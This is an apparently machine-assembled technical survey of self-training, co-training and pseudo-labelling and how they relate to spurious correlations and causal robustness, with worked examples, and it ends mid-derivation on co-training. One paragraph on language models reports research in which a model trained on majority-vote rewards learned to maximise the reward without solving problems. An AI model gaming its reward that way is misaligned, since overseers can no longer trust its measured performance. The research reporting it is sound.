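# Self-training, co-training and adversarial perturbation, and their link to causal robustness

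## Spurious correlation, causes and three ways to make a training example

Self-training, co-training and adversarial perturbation produce extra training examples without asking people to label more data. In self-training, a machine-learning model assigns labels to new inputs and then trains on them. In co-training, two models label new inputs for each other, each using a different part of the input. Adversarial perturbation starts from labeled examples, alters the inputs to increase the model's error, and keeps the original labels. Researchers developed all three methods to make models more accurate on new data. They later asked whether the extra examples also change which features a model relies on, a question they mostly discuss in terms of causes.

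### Labels, generalisation and shift

A classifier is a function f that takes an input X, such as a bird photograph or a doctor's note, and guesses its label Y, such as the kind of bird or the diagnosis. Training adjusts the function until its guesses agree with the correct answers that people have recorded for a set of examples, called the labelled data. Unlabelled data are inputs without recorded answers. They are usually plentiful because labelling takes skilled time. For example, four medical students annotated the 4,405 excerpts from patient notes used in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). A pseudo-label is a label used in training that comes from a model instead of a person.

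A model generalises if it also does well on inputs outside its training data. The standard check is to hold back part of the labelled data as a test set. But the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the data a model is used on often come from a different one. This difference is called a distribution shift. The source data are the labelled data a model first trains on, and the target data come from the setting where people will use it.

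### What makes a correlation spurious

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey, illustrates spurious correlation with a medical research centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from the free text of patient records from several hospitals. The condition is more common at some hospitals, perhaps because they specialise in it. The staff also write differently, and at one hospital every note may open with the same boilerplate. In the pooled training data, the boilerplate therefore predicts the diagnosis. The classifier learns to rely on it, so accuracy falls on records from hospitals outside the training set.

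Their definition has two conditions. First, some factor Z, here the hospital, must be informative about both the input X and the label Y in the training data. Second, Y and Z must depend on each other in a way that isn't guaranteed to hold outside that data. A classifier will then learn to use the parts of X that carry information about Z, and it can make errors when the relation between Z and Y changes.

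Real notes behave much like this. Ding and colleagues' corpus drew them from the University of Washington Medical Center and from MIMIC-III, which includes intensive-care discharge notes. Annotators marked drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, a gap that probably reflects how the corpus builders sampled each site more than differences between the patients. Ding and colleagues trained a plain classifier on samples in which half the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive, then varied that balance in the test set. Performance dropped as more of the positive cases came from MIMIC. A second classifier made a prediction for each possible source and averaged the predictions, weighted by how common each source was. Its performance varied much less. With numerical sentence representations as input, it scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the plain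 classifier on a precision–recall measure whose maximum is 1.

When the balance moved the other way, so that positives came from Washington even more often than in training, the plain classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02. A spurious feature is useful for as long as the correlation holds, which is one reason ordinary training picks it up. Another, according to Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, is that training minimises average error regardless of which features the model uses, so the model tends to rely on a spurious feature that is easier to learn. Much of the literature calls such features shortcuts. Removing the correlation from the training data is a blunt remedy, but it remained a strong baseline in the benchmarks of *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying shifts in where records come from.

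*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) reduces the problem to a single number, α. Suppose that pizza tends to get good reviews and sushi bad ones. Negative reviews have probability (1 + α)/4 for sushi and (1 − α)/4 for pizza, and these probabilities are reversed for positive reviews. A review that mentions sushi is then negative with probability (1 + α)/2, even though swapping one food word for the other would not change the reviewer's opinion of the meal. If α is 0.8, predicting from the food word alone is right 90% of the time, but the same rule is right only 10% of the time on data where α is −0.8.

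Core features have the same relation to the label wherever people use the model. Spurious features correlate with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting an input x into a core part xᶜ and a spurious part xˢ, where P(xᶜ | y) is the same in training and test but P(xˢ | y) differs. In the hospital example, phrases that state clinical facts are core and the boilerplate is spurious.

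The line between spurious and other correlations is less clear than the notation suggests. Feder and colleagues note that the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. Its relation to the label shifts, but they do not call it spurious because the word has a direct causal connection with the reviewer's judgement. Other correlations are stable even though neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but a model could predict one from the other fairly well. It would probably continue to do so, which means the correlation hardly meets Feder and colleagues' second condition for being spurious.

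Most machine-learning researchers do not use a causal definition of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. Far more appealed to whether a correlation generalises (126) or is relevant to the task (104). The causal definition has the advantage of making plain that an analyst must know, or assume, how the data came about. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) argues that, for judgements of text quality, where the quality itself is unobserved and there is one body of observational data, no statistic computed from texts, features and labels can settle which associations are spurious.

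### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph records that knowledge. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly causes the second, and a double-headed arrow marks a common cause that the graph leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to explain interventions and counterfactuals. The gas level and the igniter cause the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism alone. For example, somebody could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. This intervention breaks the arrows that point into the flame. The meat cooks differently, but the gas knob stays where it was. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under such a change, such as "had the flame been low,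 the meat would have been rare."

For the hospital example, Feder and colleagues draw this graph:

Y → X ← Z, with Y ↔ Z and X → f(X)

The diagnosis Y and the hospital Z both shape the text X, and the prediction f(X) depends on the text. The double-headed arrow stands for the correlation between Y and Z. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give two possible origins for this correlation. One is confounding, where something unobserved influences both Y and Z. The other is selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both, and the gap between Washington and MIMIC looks at least partly like this. Confounding and selection can each differ between settings while the ordinary arrows stay the same, which gives a causal meaning to the phrase "not guaranteed to hold".

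X(z) denotes the note that would have been written had the hospital been z and the diagnosis the same. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to the hospital if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all hospitals z and z′. Nobody can check this on ordinary records, because each note exists in only one version. But the graph implies that, among patients with the same diagnosis, an invariant classifier's predictions are statistically independent of the hospital, or f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and this can be checked. If the graph is right, a classifier that violates this condition is not invariant, but one that satisfies it may still give different predictions for different versions of the same note. The condition depends on the direction of the graph's arrows and can differ where the text causes the label, as in content moderation.

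### Two tests of what a model uses

An analyst can sometimes make the missing version by hand. An invariance test changes Z but keeps the true label fixed, so the prediction should stay the same. For the hospital classifier, the analyst would restyle a note in another hospital's format. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that changes Y, so the prediction should change too. Here the analyst would edit a note so that the patient no longer has the condition, but leave the boilerplate in place.

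Current language models still fail invariance tests. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether small open models could decide from a discharge summary if a patient had a given disease. They swapped one gender word in the prompt and left the summary unchanged. Across 16 diseases for which they judged gender diagnostically irrelevant, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, with the highest rate for hypertension. Since the clinical evidence was the same, one answer in each differing pair must be wrong.

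Neither test is enough alone. A classifier that gives every patient the same diagnosis passes every invariance test. A sensitivity test catches this classifier, and also one that relies only on spurious features, because those features are the same in both versions while the correct labels differ. A model that uses both core and spurious features is harder to catch, because it may classify both versions correctly when the clinical wording is plain but still rely on the boilerplate when the wording is vague.

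### Waterbirds and the worst group

Much of the controlled evidence comes from images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background and 5% on the other. Bird and background together define four groups, and one of them, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

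A classifier that ignored the bird and went entirely by the background would be right on 95% of images mixed in these proportions, and on none in the two mismatched groups. Average accuracy hides that, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. With D_g as the test examples in group g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (number of examples in D_g that f labels correctly) / |D_g|

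Standard training of a common image network gave 97.3% average accuracy on test images, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned from these exceptions a rule that worked on new birds. When Sagawa and colleagues trained for the worst group instead of the average, and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%, so the photographs contain enough information to do much better. However, this method requires the group of every training image, which unlabelled data don't include.

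Adding more images from the rare groups helps, but the choice of images also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose a subset of training data, reports 52.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with random selection and 63.7% after adjusting the mix of groups. With that mix held fixed, choosing difficult examples gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%, a difference about as large as the gain from adjusting the mix.

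Waterbirds is a simplified test. Bell and Wang point out that the dataset treats background as irrelevant to telling waterbirds from landbirds, which is a choice about how to define the task rather than a fact about birds. Its groups are also coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy when the mix of species changed within the smallest group. A good score on the four groups is therefore evidence about how a method handles this one shortcut, but not much more.

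Larger models do not reliably remove the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. On pictures of cars with two spurious features at once, worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.05 with model size, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.41 with training data size. These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, but they suggest looking at the data first.

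### Three ways to make an example

A training example pairs an input with a label. Each of the three methods keeps one and generates the other.

| Method | Holds fixed | Makes | The new pair is correct only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | A real input | A new label, from the model's own prediction | The prediction is right |
| Co-training | A real input | A new label, from a classifier that uses another view of the input | The other classifier is right |
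| Adversarial perturbation | An old label | A new input, altered to raise the model's error | The alteration leaves the true label unchanged |

A correct pair need not be useful, and an incorrect one can do harm. For example, Waterbirds has few images like an unlabelled photograph of a duck in a forest. If the classifier relies on the bird, it labels the photograph "waterbird", and the new example weakens the link between background and label. If it relies on the trees, it chooses "landbird" and the example strengthens the shortcut. The effect of an adversarial change depends largely on whether the altered pixels belong to the duck or the forest.

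Feder and colleagues mention the three methods together in a footnote to their discussion of counterfactual examples, which show what an input would have been if one factor had been different. They describe the methods as part of a long history of constructing new examples and labels to improve generalisation, and remark that the connection to spurious correlation had gone unexplored until recently. They cite two studies. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses what self-training does when a correlation in the source data is absent from the target data. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) relates the value of unlabelled text to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Both studies bear on which constructed examples carry information that separates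 core features from spurious ones, a question that applies equally to co-training and adversarial perturbation.

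## Self-training: labels from the model's own predictions

Self-training needs a set of labelled examples, a usually much larger set of unlabelled inputs, and a model that attaches a probability to each prediction. A standard version runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Use the model to predict a label for every unlabelled input.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95.
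4. Train on the labelled examples together with the inputs kept in step 3, treating the predictions as correct answers.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when the labels settle or when accuracy on held-out examples stops rising.

The teacher is the model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. The student can start from scratch, which requires a full training run but may let it avoid some of the teacher's mistakes. It can also be the same network as the teacher, in which case the labels change as it trains. A high threshold keeps out many wrong labels, but the inputs that pass are mostly ones the model already handles well.

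A hard label is the single most probable class, and a soft label is the full set of probabilities, such as 0.7 for waterbird and 0.3 for landbird. Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of p and trains on a label that gives it q. Under the usual loss (cross-entropy), the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for "waterbird" is p − q. A soft label from the same model on the same input has q = p, so the gradient is zero. A hard label has q = 1 and pushes p up from 0.7. A soft label can therefore change a student only if the student differs from its teacher or gets a different version of the input.

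### From signal detection to word senses

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern appearing at random. If a teacher gives it the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher's answers with the machine's own output. This version does not converge to the best detector, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

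Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used the full loop to work out the meanings of ambiguous words. "Plant", for example, can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky had 7,538 uses of it and labelled none of them by hand. Uses near the word "life" got the first meaning (82 of them) and uses near "manufacturing" got the second (106), which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier then ranked all the neighbouring words and phrases by the logarithm of

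P(meaning A | clue) / P(meaning B | clue)

and labelled each new use by the highest-ranked clue it contained. "Animal" went with the living sense and "equipment" with the factory sense, so confident predictions based on those words joined the training set and brought further clues with them. By the end "plant growth" headed the list, and the two seed words had dropped from the top.

Yarowsky added a rule that a word seldom changes its meaning within a document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, repeated uses of a word had the document's majority meaning 99.8% of the time. With this rule, the algorithm could use labels from the same document to label a sentence that shared no clue with the labelled ones, and to correct a label that disagreed with the majority.

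Across 12 ambiguous words, always guessing the more common meaning would be right 63.9% of the time. Self-training reached 90.6% when it started from two seed words and 94.8% when it started from dictionary definitions. Applying the document rule in every round raised the dictionary result to 96.5%. The same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples got 96.1%, but without the document rule. Bad seed words could greatly reduce accuracy. For "sake" (a benefit or a drink), the two seed words gave 59.6%, while always guessing the more common meaning gave 82.8%.

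If new examples weakened the evidence for a clue and a label's probability fell below the threshold, the system returned the labelled example to the unlabelled pool and could later give it the other meaning. Yarowsky still found that some strong clues stayed linked to the wrong meaning, and tried to correct this by widening the window of neighbouring words and randomly varying the threshold.

### Boundaries in the gaps

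The uses of "plant" fall into two fairly separate groups, and a few labels in each group can spread to the rest. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, built this kind of structure into the training objective. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1, a 90–10 prediction 0.47, and a 99–1 prediction 0.08. Entropy minimisation adds the average entropy on unlabelled inputs to the ordinary loss:

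loss = average of −log p(y | x) on labelled examples + λ × average of H on unlabelled inputs

The weight λ controls how much the unlabelled inputs count. A classifier's prediction switches from one class to another at its decision boundary, so predictions near the boundary are uncertain and have high entropy. Moving the boundary from a dense region of unlabelled inputs to a sparse one lowers the total entropy because fewer inputs lie near it.

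Hard pseudo-labels have much the same effect. In *Pseudo-Label* (2013), Lee had a neural network relabel each unlabelled input with its currently most probable class at every update. The weight on these examples grew during training, so the poor early labels had little influence. The loss on a pseudo-labelled example is −ln of the highest class probability, so a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. Again, most of the loss comes from inputs near the boundary. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the network's error from about 22% to 16%.

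Both methods depend on the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same dense group tend to have the same label, so the right boundary passes through regions with few examples. This can be false. Suppose a school predicts from practice scores who will pass an exam, the pass mark is 60, and most students score between 55 and 65. The right boundary goes through the densest part of the data, and entropy minimisation pushes the model's boundary away from it.

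Self-training could fail more seriously on the hospital notes from the previous section. If two hospitals use different templates, their notes may form two clear clusters, each with notes from patients with and without the condition. The widest gap in the data then lies between the hospitals. With few labelled notes and a large λ, the boundary can settle in that gap, so the classifier separates notes by template instead of by condition.

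Grandvalet and Bengio found that adjusting the weight of the unlabelled data made the method robust when the cluster assumption did not hold. When the unlabelled examples in their experiments carried no information, the minimum-entropy solution discarded them and did as well as ordinary supervised training. Misleading data, like the notes with two templates, are harder to guard against than uninformative data, because the labelled examples used to choose λ may contain the same correlation between hospital and diagnosis.

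### Parsers trained on their own parses

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which words form a noun phrase and what that phrase attaches to. It is useful for studying when self-training works, because researchers got very different results from much the same data. Most started from the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences that annotators had parsed by hand. They scored a parser by its f-score, 2PR/(P + R), on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision P is the share of the parser's phrases that match the hand-made parse, and recall R is the share of hand-made phrases that the parser finds.

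Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, trained a parser on about a million words of the treebank and ran it over some 30 million words of unparsed *Journal* text. Charniak then treated the parser's most probable parses as correct and added their statistics to the original ones. On sentences of up to 40 words, the average of precision and recall rose from 86.95 to 87.45, with about 0.1 of the gain due to a separate change to the parser. Self-training therefore helped slightly, though not much for thirty times as much text. Later papers, including some that Charniak co-wrote, nevertheless cite this as a case where it gave no improvement.

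McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, got a clearer gain by retraining a parser on labels chosen by a second model. The parser proposed its 50 most probable parses for each sentence, and the second model, the reranker, chose among them using about 1.3 million features, many of which the parser could not represent. When the parser retrained on its own top parses of unlabelled news articles, its f-score on development data fell from 90.3 to about 90.0. When it retrained on the reranker's choices, the score rose to 91.0. Adding 1.75 million automatically parsed sentences to the training data, and counting the hand-parsed sentences five times, raised the f-score of the parser and reranker together from 91.3 to 92.1 on the final test.

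In *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2008) tested whether labels must reach a certain accuracy before self-training works by throwing away 90% of the hand-parsed sentences. The table combines their results with the 2006 ones and gives the f-score of the parser alone, before and after it trained on a million machine-parsed sentences. The two rows use different test sentences, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

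| Hand-parsed sentences | Before | After, with the parser's own labels | After, with the reranker's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| About 40,000 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

The weaker parser improved by training on its own labels and the stronger one did not, so a simple accuracy threshold cannot explain when self-training works. Reichart and Rappoport (2007), in *Self-Training for Enhancement and Domain Adaptation of Statistical Parsers*, had already found large gains with even less labelled data. They started with between 100 and 2,000 hand-parsed sentences, had the parser label thousands more in a single pass, and kept every parse without checking its quality. They needed 700 hand-parsed sentences to reach an f-score of 80, compared with 1,400 for ordinary training.

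Steedman's team had earlier tried a more cautious procedure on the same problem and gained nothing. In each round, their parser labelled 30 sentences and kept the 20 it was most confident about. (They had more success when two parsers labelled sentences for each other.) Reichart and Rappoport tested whether poor selection was the cause by repeating the procedure with a perfect selector, which picked the best parses by comparing them with the hand-made ones. This still gave no improvement. Choosing the best 2,000 of 3,000 sentences at once helped only a little, so they concluded that the small amount of added text was a major cause of the failure. This suggests that the standard recipe's careful selection by confidence can matter less than covering enough new material.

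Which new material helps a parser depends on how much training data it started with. With small seed sets, Reichart and Rappoport found that self-training was most likely to help on sentences with many unknown words. With the full treebank, McClosky and colleagues found that new pairings of words predicted where self-training would help, but unknown words predicted little. The machine-parsed text added about 4.8 million word pairs to the treebank's roughly 330,000. When two words appear in the training data only separately, the parser can often use context to connect them, and its parse then records the connection for later use. When McClosky and colleagues copied only the statistics about main words from the retrained parser into the original one, they recovered 0.3 points of the 1.0-point gain.

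The reranker also contributed judgements based on features outside the parser's own model. When McClosky and colleagues restricted the reranker to features that the parser already roughly captured, the final score was 90.4, compared with 91.3 for the full set and 91.0 for a set describing the edges of phrases. They took this as confirmation that the improvement came from the outside features. However, the same restricted reranker also chose the final parses, so some of the deficit may come from weaker reranking at test time rather than from worse training labels.

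The experiments suggest that self-training can help when the labels carry information the student could not have produced alone, or when the student has seen so little that even its own rough labels extend what it covers. Neither condition applied much to Charniak's parser. It also helps if the unlabelled text comes from the domain where people will use the parser. *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British National Corpus using in-domain self-training* reports that a million machine-parsed sentences from that corpus of general British English raised the two-stage system's score by 1.7 points on the corpus itself and by 0.4 on the *Journal*. Success with one kind of parser did not guarantee success with another. *Deep Contextualized Self-training for Low Resource Dependency Parsing* (2019) notes that several groups had failed to get a benefit for dependency parsing, which links each word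 directly to the word it depends on.

### Noise and augmentation

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification*, gave the student something to learn by making its task harder than the teacher's. They began with a teacher network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The teacher labelled 300 million other images in their original form. The student, which was at least as large as the teacher, had to reproduce those labels from randomly distorted copies of the images, with parts of its own network randomly switched off. The trained student then became the teacher for another round. The final student classified 88.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, 2 points above the previous best. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that earlier networks tended to get wrong, the best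 score rose from 61.0% to 83.7%.

*FixMatch*, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), does the same thing inside a single network. The network predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a flipped or shifted version. If the top probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the hard label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labelled images and 88.61% with only 40, or four per class.

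Distortion keeps the gradient from vanishing because the two copies of an image get different predictions. It also adds knowledge from outside the model, because whoever picks the distortions decides that a duck remains a duck when the picture is rotated or its colours change. The student learns to ignore those changes, but the benefit doesn't extend to changes that weren't included. None of the usual distortions replaces a forest background with a lake, so a network could give consistent answers across all of them and still classify the duck by its background.

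Both systems are now some way behind the best methods. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) adjusted the teacher during training according to how well its student did on labelled images, and reached 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Other researchers replaced FixMatch's fixed threshold with lower ones for classes that the network was slow to learn. The larger change is that people now usually start with a network already trained on an enormous collection of images. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) reports that adjusting a small part of such a network on labelled data alone often works as well as methods that also use unlabelled data. It also reports that self-training is still useful when the labels are made by combining the predictions of several differently adapted networks.

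### Confirmation bias

When a model trains on its own wrong labels, it becomes more confident in them and therefore harder to correct. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias. It can happen quickly, as a classifier that only counts words shows. Suppose the classifier has five labelled restaurant reviews that mention sushi, three negative and two positive, so it gives any sushi review a 60% chance of being negative. Suppose also that 60% of all sushi reviews are actually positive.

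The classifier now labels 100 new sushi reviews. With hard labels and no threshold, it labels all of them negative, and 60 of those labels are wrong. After retraining, its estimate is (3 + 100)/105, or 98% negative. The estimate has risen from 60% without any further evidence about sushi, and it would now pass a threshold of 0.95. Soft labels would have kept it at (3 + 60)/105, or 60%.

In this case a threshold in the first round would have prevented the damage, because 60% is too low to pass. A threshold doesn't help when a model starts out confident and wrong, as a classifier might be about a hospital's boilerplate. Other remedies limit how far an error can spread. Yarowsky's system could withdraw a label it had assigned, and McClosky and colleagues gave the hand-parsed sentences extra weight. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and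 colleagues (2020) trained on pairs of images blended together, with their labels blended too, which discourages overconfident predictions. They also included some labelled examples in every training batch.

A more direct remedy is to measure the teacher's bias and subtract it. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, have a fixed teacher label both the unlabelled inputs and the inputs that already have trusted labels. Their method builds on earlier statistical work and uses the loss

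L = L(trusted labels) + λ × [L(teacher's labels, unlabelled inputs) − L(teacher's labels, labelled inputs)]

If both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, the two terms in the square brackets are equal on average, so the teacher's errors cancel however bad they are. In the sushi example, the trusted labels are 60% negative and the teacher's labels are 100% negative on both sets. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 0.6 + (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.6. This estimate still has the sampling error of the small trusted set, but the pseudo-labels no longer make it worse.

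The correction pays off when the teacher is good. The trusted labels and the teacher's labels then nearly cancel on the small labelled set, and what remains is mostly the loss on the large unlabelled set, which varies less from one sample to another. Shoham and colleagues show that their bound on this variation is lowest when

λ* = 1/(1 + r) × σ²/(σ² + σₑ²)

Here r is the number of labelled inputs divided by the number of unlabelled ones, σ² is the variance of the training gradients from true labels, and σₑ² is the variance of the difference between those gradients and the ones from the teacher's labels. With 20 labelled inputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones, λ* is about 0.88 if σₑ² is a ninth of σ², and about 0.49 if the two are equal. Nobody knows these variances in advance, so the method adjusts λ during training.

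In one experiment, Shoham and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs, using a teacher trained on about 800 faces of people over 30 and as few as 10 of younger people. Ordinary pseudo-labelling did worse than training on the roughly 700 trusted labels alone, and the corrected methods did better. In predicting house prices, adjusting λ during training had no clear advantage over setting it beforehand.

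The cancellation requires the labelled and unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution, as Shoham and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption fits a teacher that fails on a minority within one population, but not a classifier moved to a new hospital, because trusted labels from the old hospital reveal only the mistakes the teacher makes there.

### Language models trained on their own answers

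For a language model, a pseudo-label is often a whole worked solution. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 solutions to each training question from a 540-billion-parameter model. They took the most common final answer as correct and trained the model on the solutions that led to it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority answer as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. A 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its score on a set of competition problems by training on the same problems without their answers.

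A simple calculation shows where such gains come from. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 45% of its samples, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 30%. It answers a second question correctly in 30% of samples but gives the same wrong answer in 50%. Its average accuracy is 37.5%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, it will always get the first right and the second wrong, for an average of 50%. A majority vote over the original model's samples would also score 50%, so training has made a single sample as accurate as the vote. It has also eliminated the correct answers the model sometimes gave to the second question. Real models carry what they learn from one question to others, so both gains and losses can be larger.

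The reward depends on whether an answer matches the majority, not on whether it is correct, so a model can maximise it by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on majority answers improved mathematical reasoning at first. After enough further training, the model learned to maximise the reward without solving the problems, and its accuracy suddenly collapsed.

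Another kind of collapse can occur when each generation of a model trains on raw text from the one before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found that rare content disappears first and later generations drift from the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse can be avoided by adding each generation's text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. Step 4 of the standard algorithm has the same safeguard because it keeps the labelled examples in the training set.

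He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, bring entropy back as a filter for worked solutions. Their method, published in July 2026, samples K solutions to each unlabelled question and groups them by final answer. With p_c as the share of solutions that give answer c, it computes

H = −(1/log K) Σ_c p_c log p_c

H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. With three samples, two matching answers give 0.58. If H is low enough, the method accepts the majority answer and keeps the shortest valid solution that reaches it. He and colleagues have so far only inserted these solutions into the prompt as worked examples, which tests the quality of the pseudo-labels but not what happens when a model is trained on them.

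The filter worked reasonably well. On four sets of maths problems, it accepted between 78% and 100% of the unlabelled questions, and between 91% and 100% of the accepted answers were correct. Accuracy barely changed compared with prompting without examples. It rose from 90% to 92% on one set and from 89% to 90% on GSM8K, fell from 88% to 86% on a third, and stayed at 100% on the last. Each set had only 50 or 100 questions, so every change amounts to one or two questions.

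He and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy is zero and the filter lets the error through. The filter also checks only final answers. A solution can reach the right number by invalid steps, and a model trained on it would get a correct label with bad reasoning.

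## Co-training: two classifiers that label for each other

A model that trains on its own labels tends to reinforce its own mistakes. In co-training, some of the labels come from a second classifier, which uses a different view of each input. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to classify web pages. One view is the text on the page, and the other is the text of the links that point to it from other pages. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does "my advisor" in a link to it. A classifier that has learned to associate "my advisor" with faculty pages can label the pages behind such links, and a classifier that uses only page text can then learn from those labels what else faculty pages contain.

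### The algorithm and the web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell start with a set L of labelled pages and a larger set U of unlabelled ones. They move u random pages from U into a small pool and repeat these steps k times:

1. Train a classifier h₁ on L, using only the words on each page.
2. Train a classifier h₂ on L, using only the words in links to each page.
3. Let h₁ label the p pages in the pool that it most confidently considers positive and the n pages that it most confidently considers negative.
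4. Let h₂ do the same.
5. Add all these pages to L with their new labels.
6. Refill the pool with 2p + 2n random pages from U.

Both classifiers train on the shared set L, so each also trains on labels it assigned itself. The method benefits from pages where one classifier is confident and the other is not. Choosing pages from a small pool worked better than choosing directly from U, presumably because the pool forces the classifiers to pick pages more typical of the whole collection.

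The data were 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, and 22% were course home pages. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing, kept the labels of 12 others (3 course pages and 9 other pages), and treated the remaining 776 as unlabelled. With p = 1, n = 3, k = 30 and u = 75, co-training added eight pages a round, or 240 in all. The table gives the average error rates. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the two views.

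| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the errors of the page classifier but hardly changed those of the link classifier, perhaps because links contain few words. The combined classifier got about 16 more test pages right in each run. This is a large gain from 12 labels, but the experiment had no self-training baseline, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the second view and how much from the extra pages.

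### Sufficiency and independence

Blum and Mitchell write an example as a pair x = (x₁, x₂) and make two assumptions about it. One is sufficiency, which means that each view determines the label. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = y

for every example that can occur. With enough labelled data, either view alone would allow perfect classification.

Sufficiency already lets labels spread. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, even if the links to them differ. If the links to one of them use the same words as the links to a third page, the third page must have that label too. Blum and Mitchell represent this as a graph in which every page joins its text to its link words. All pages in a connected component share a label, so one labelled page settles the whole component. If the components have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that m labelled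 pages leave the next page's label undetermined is

Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ

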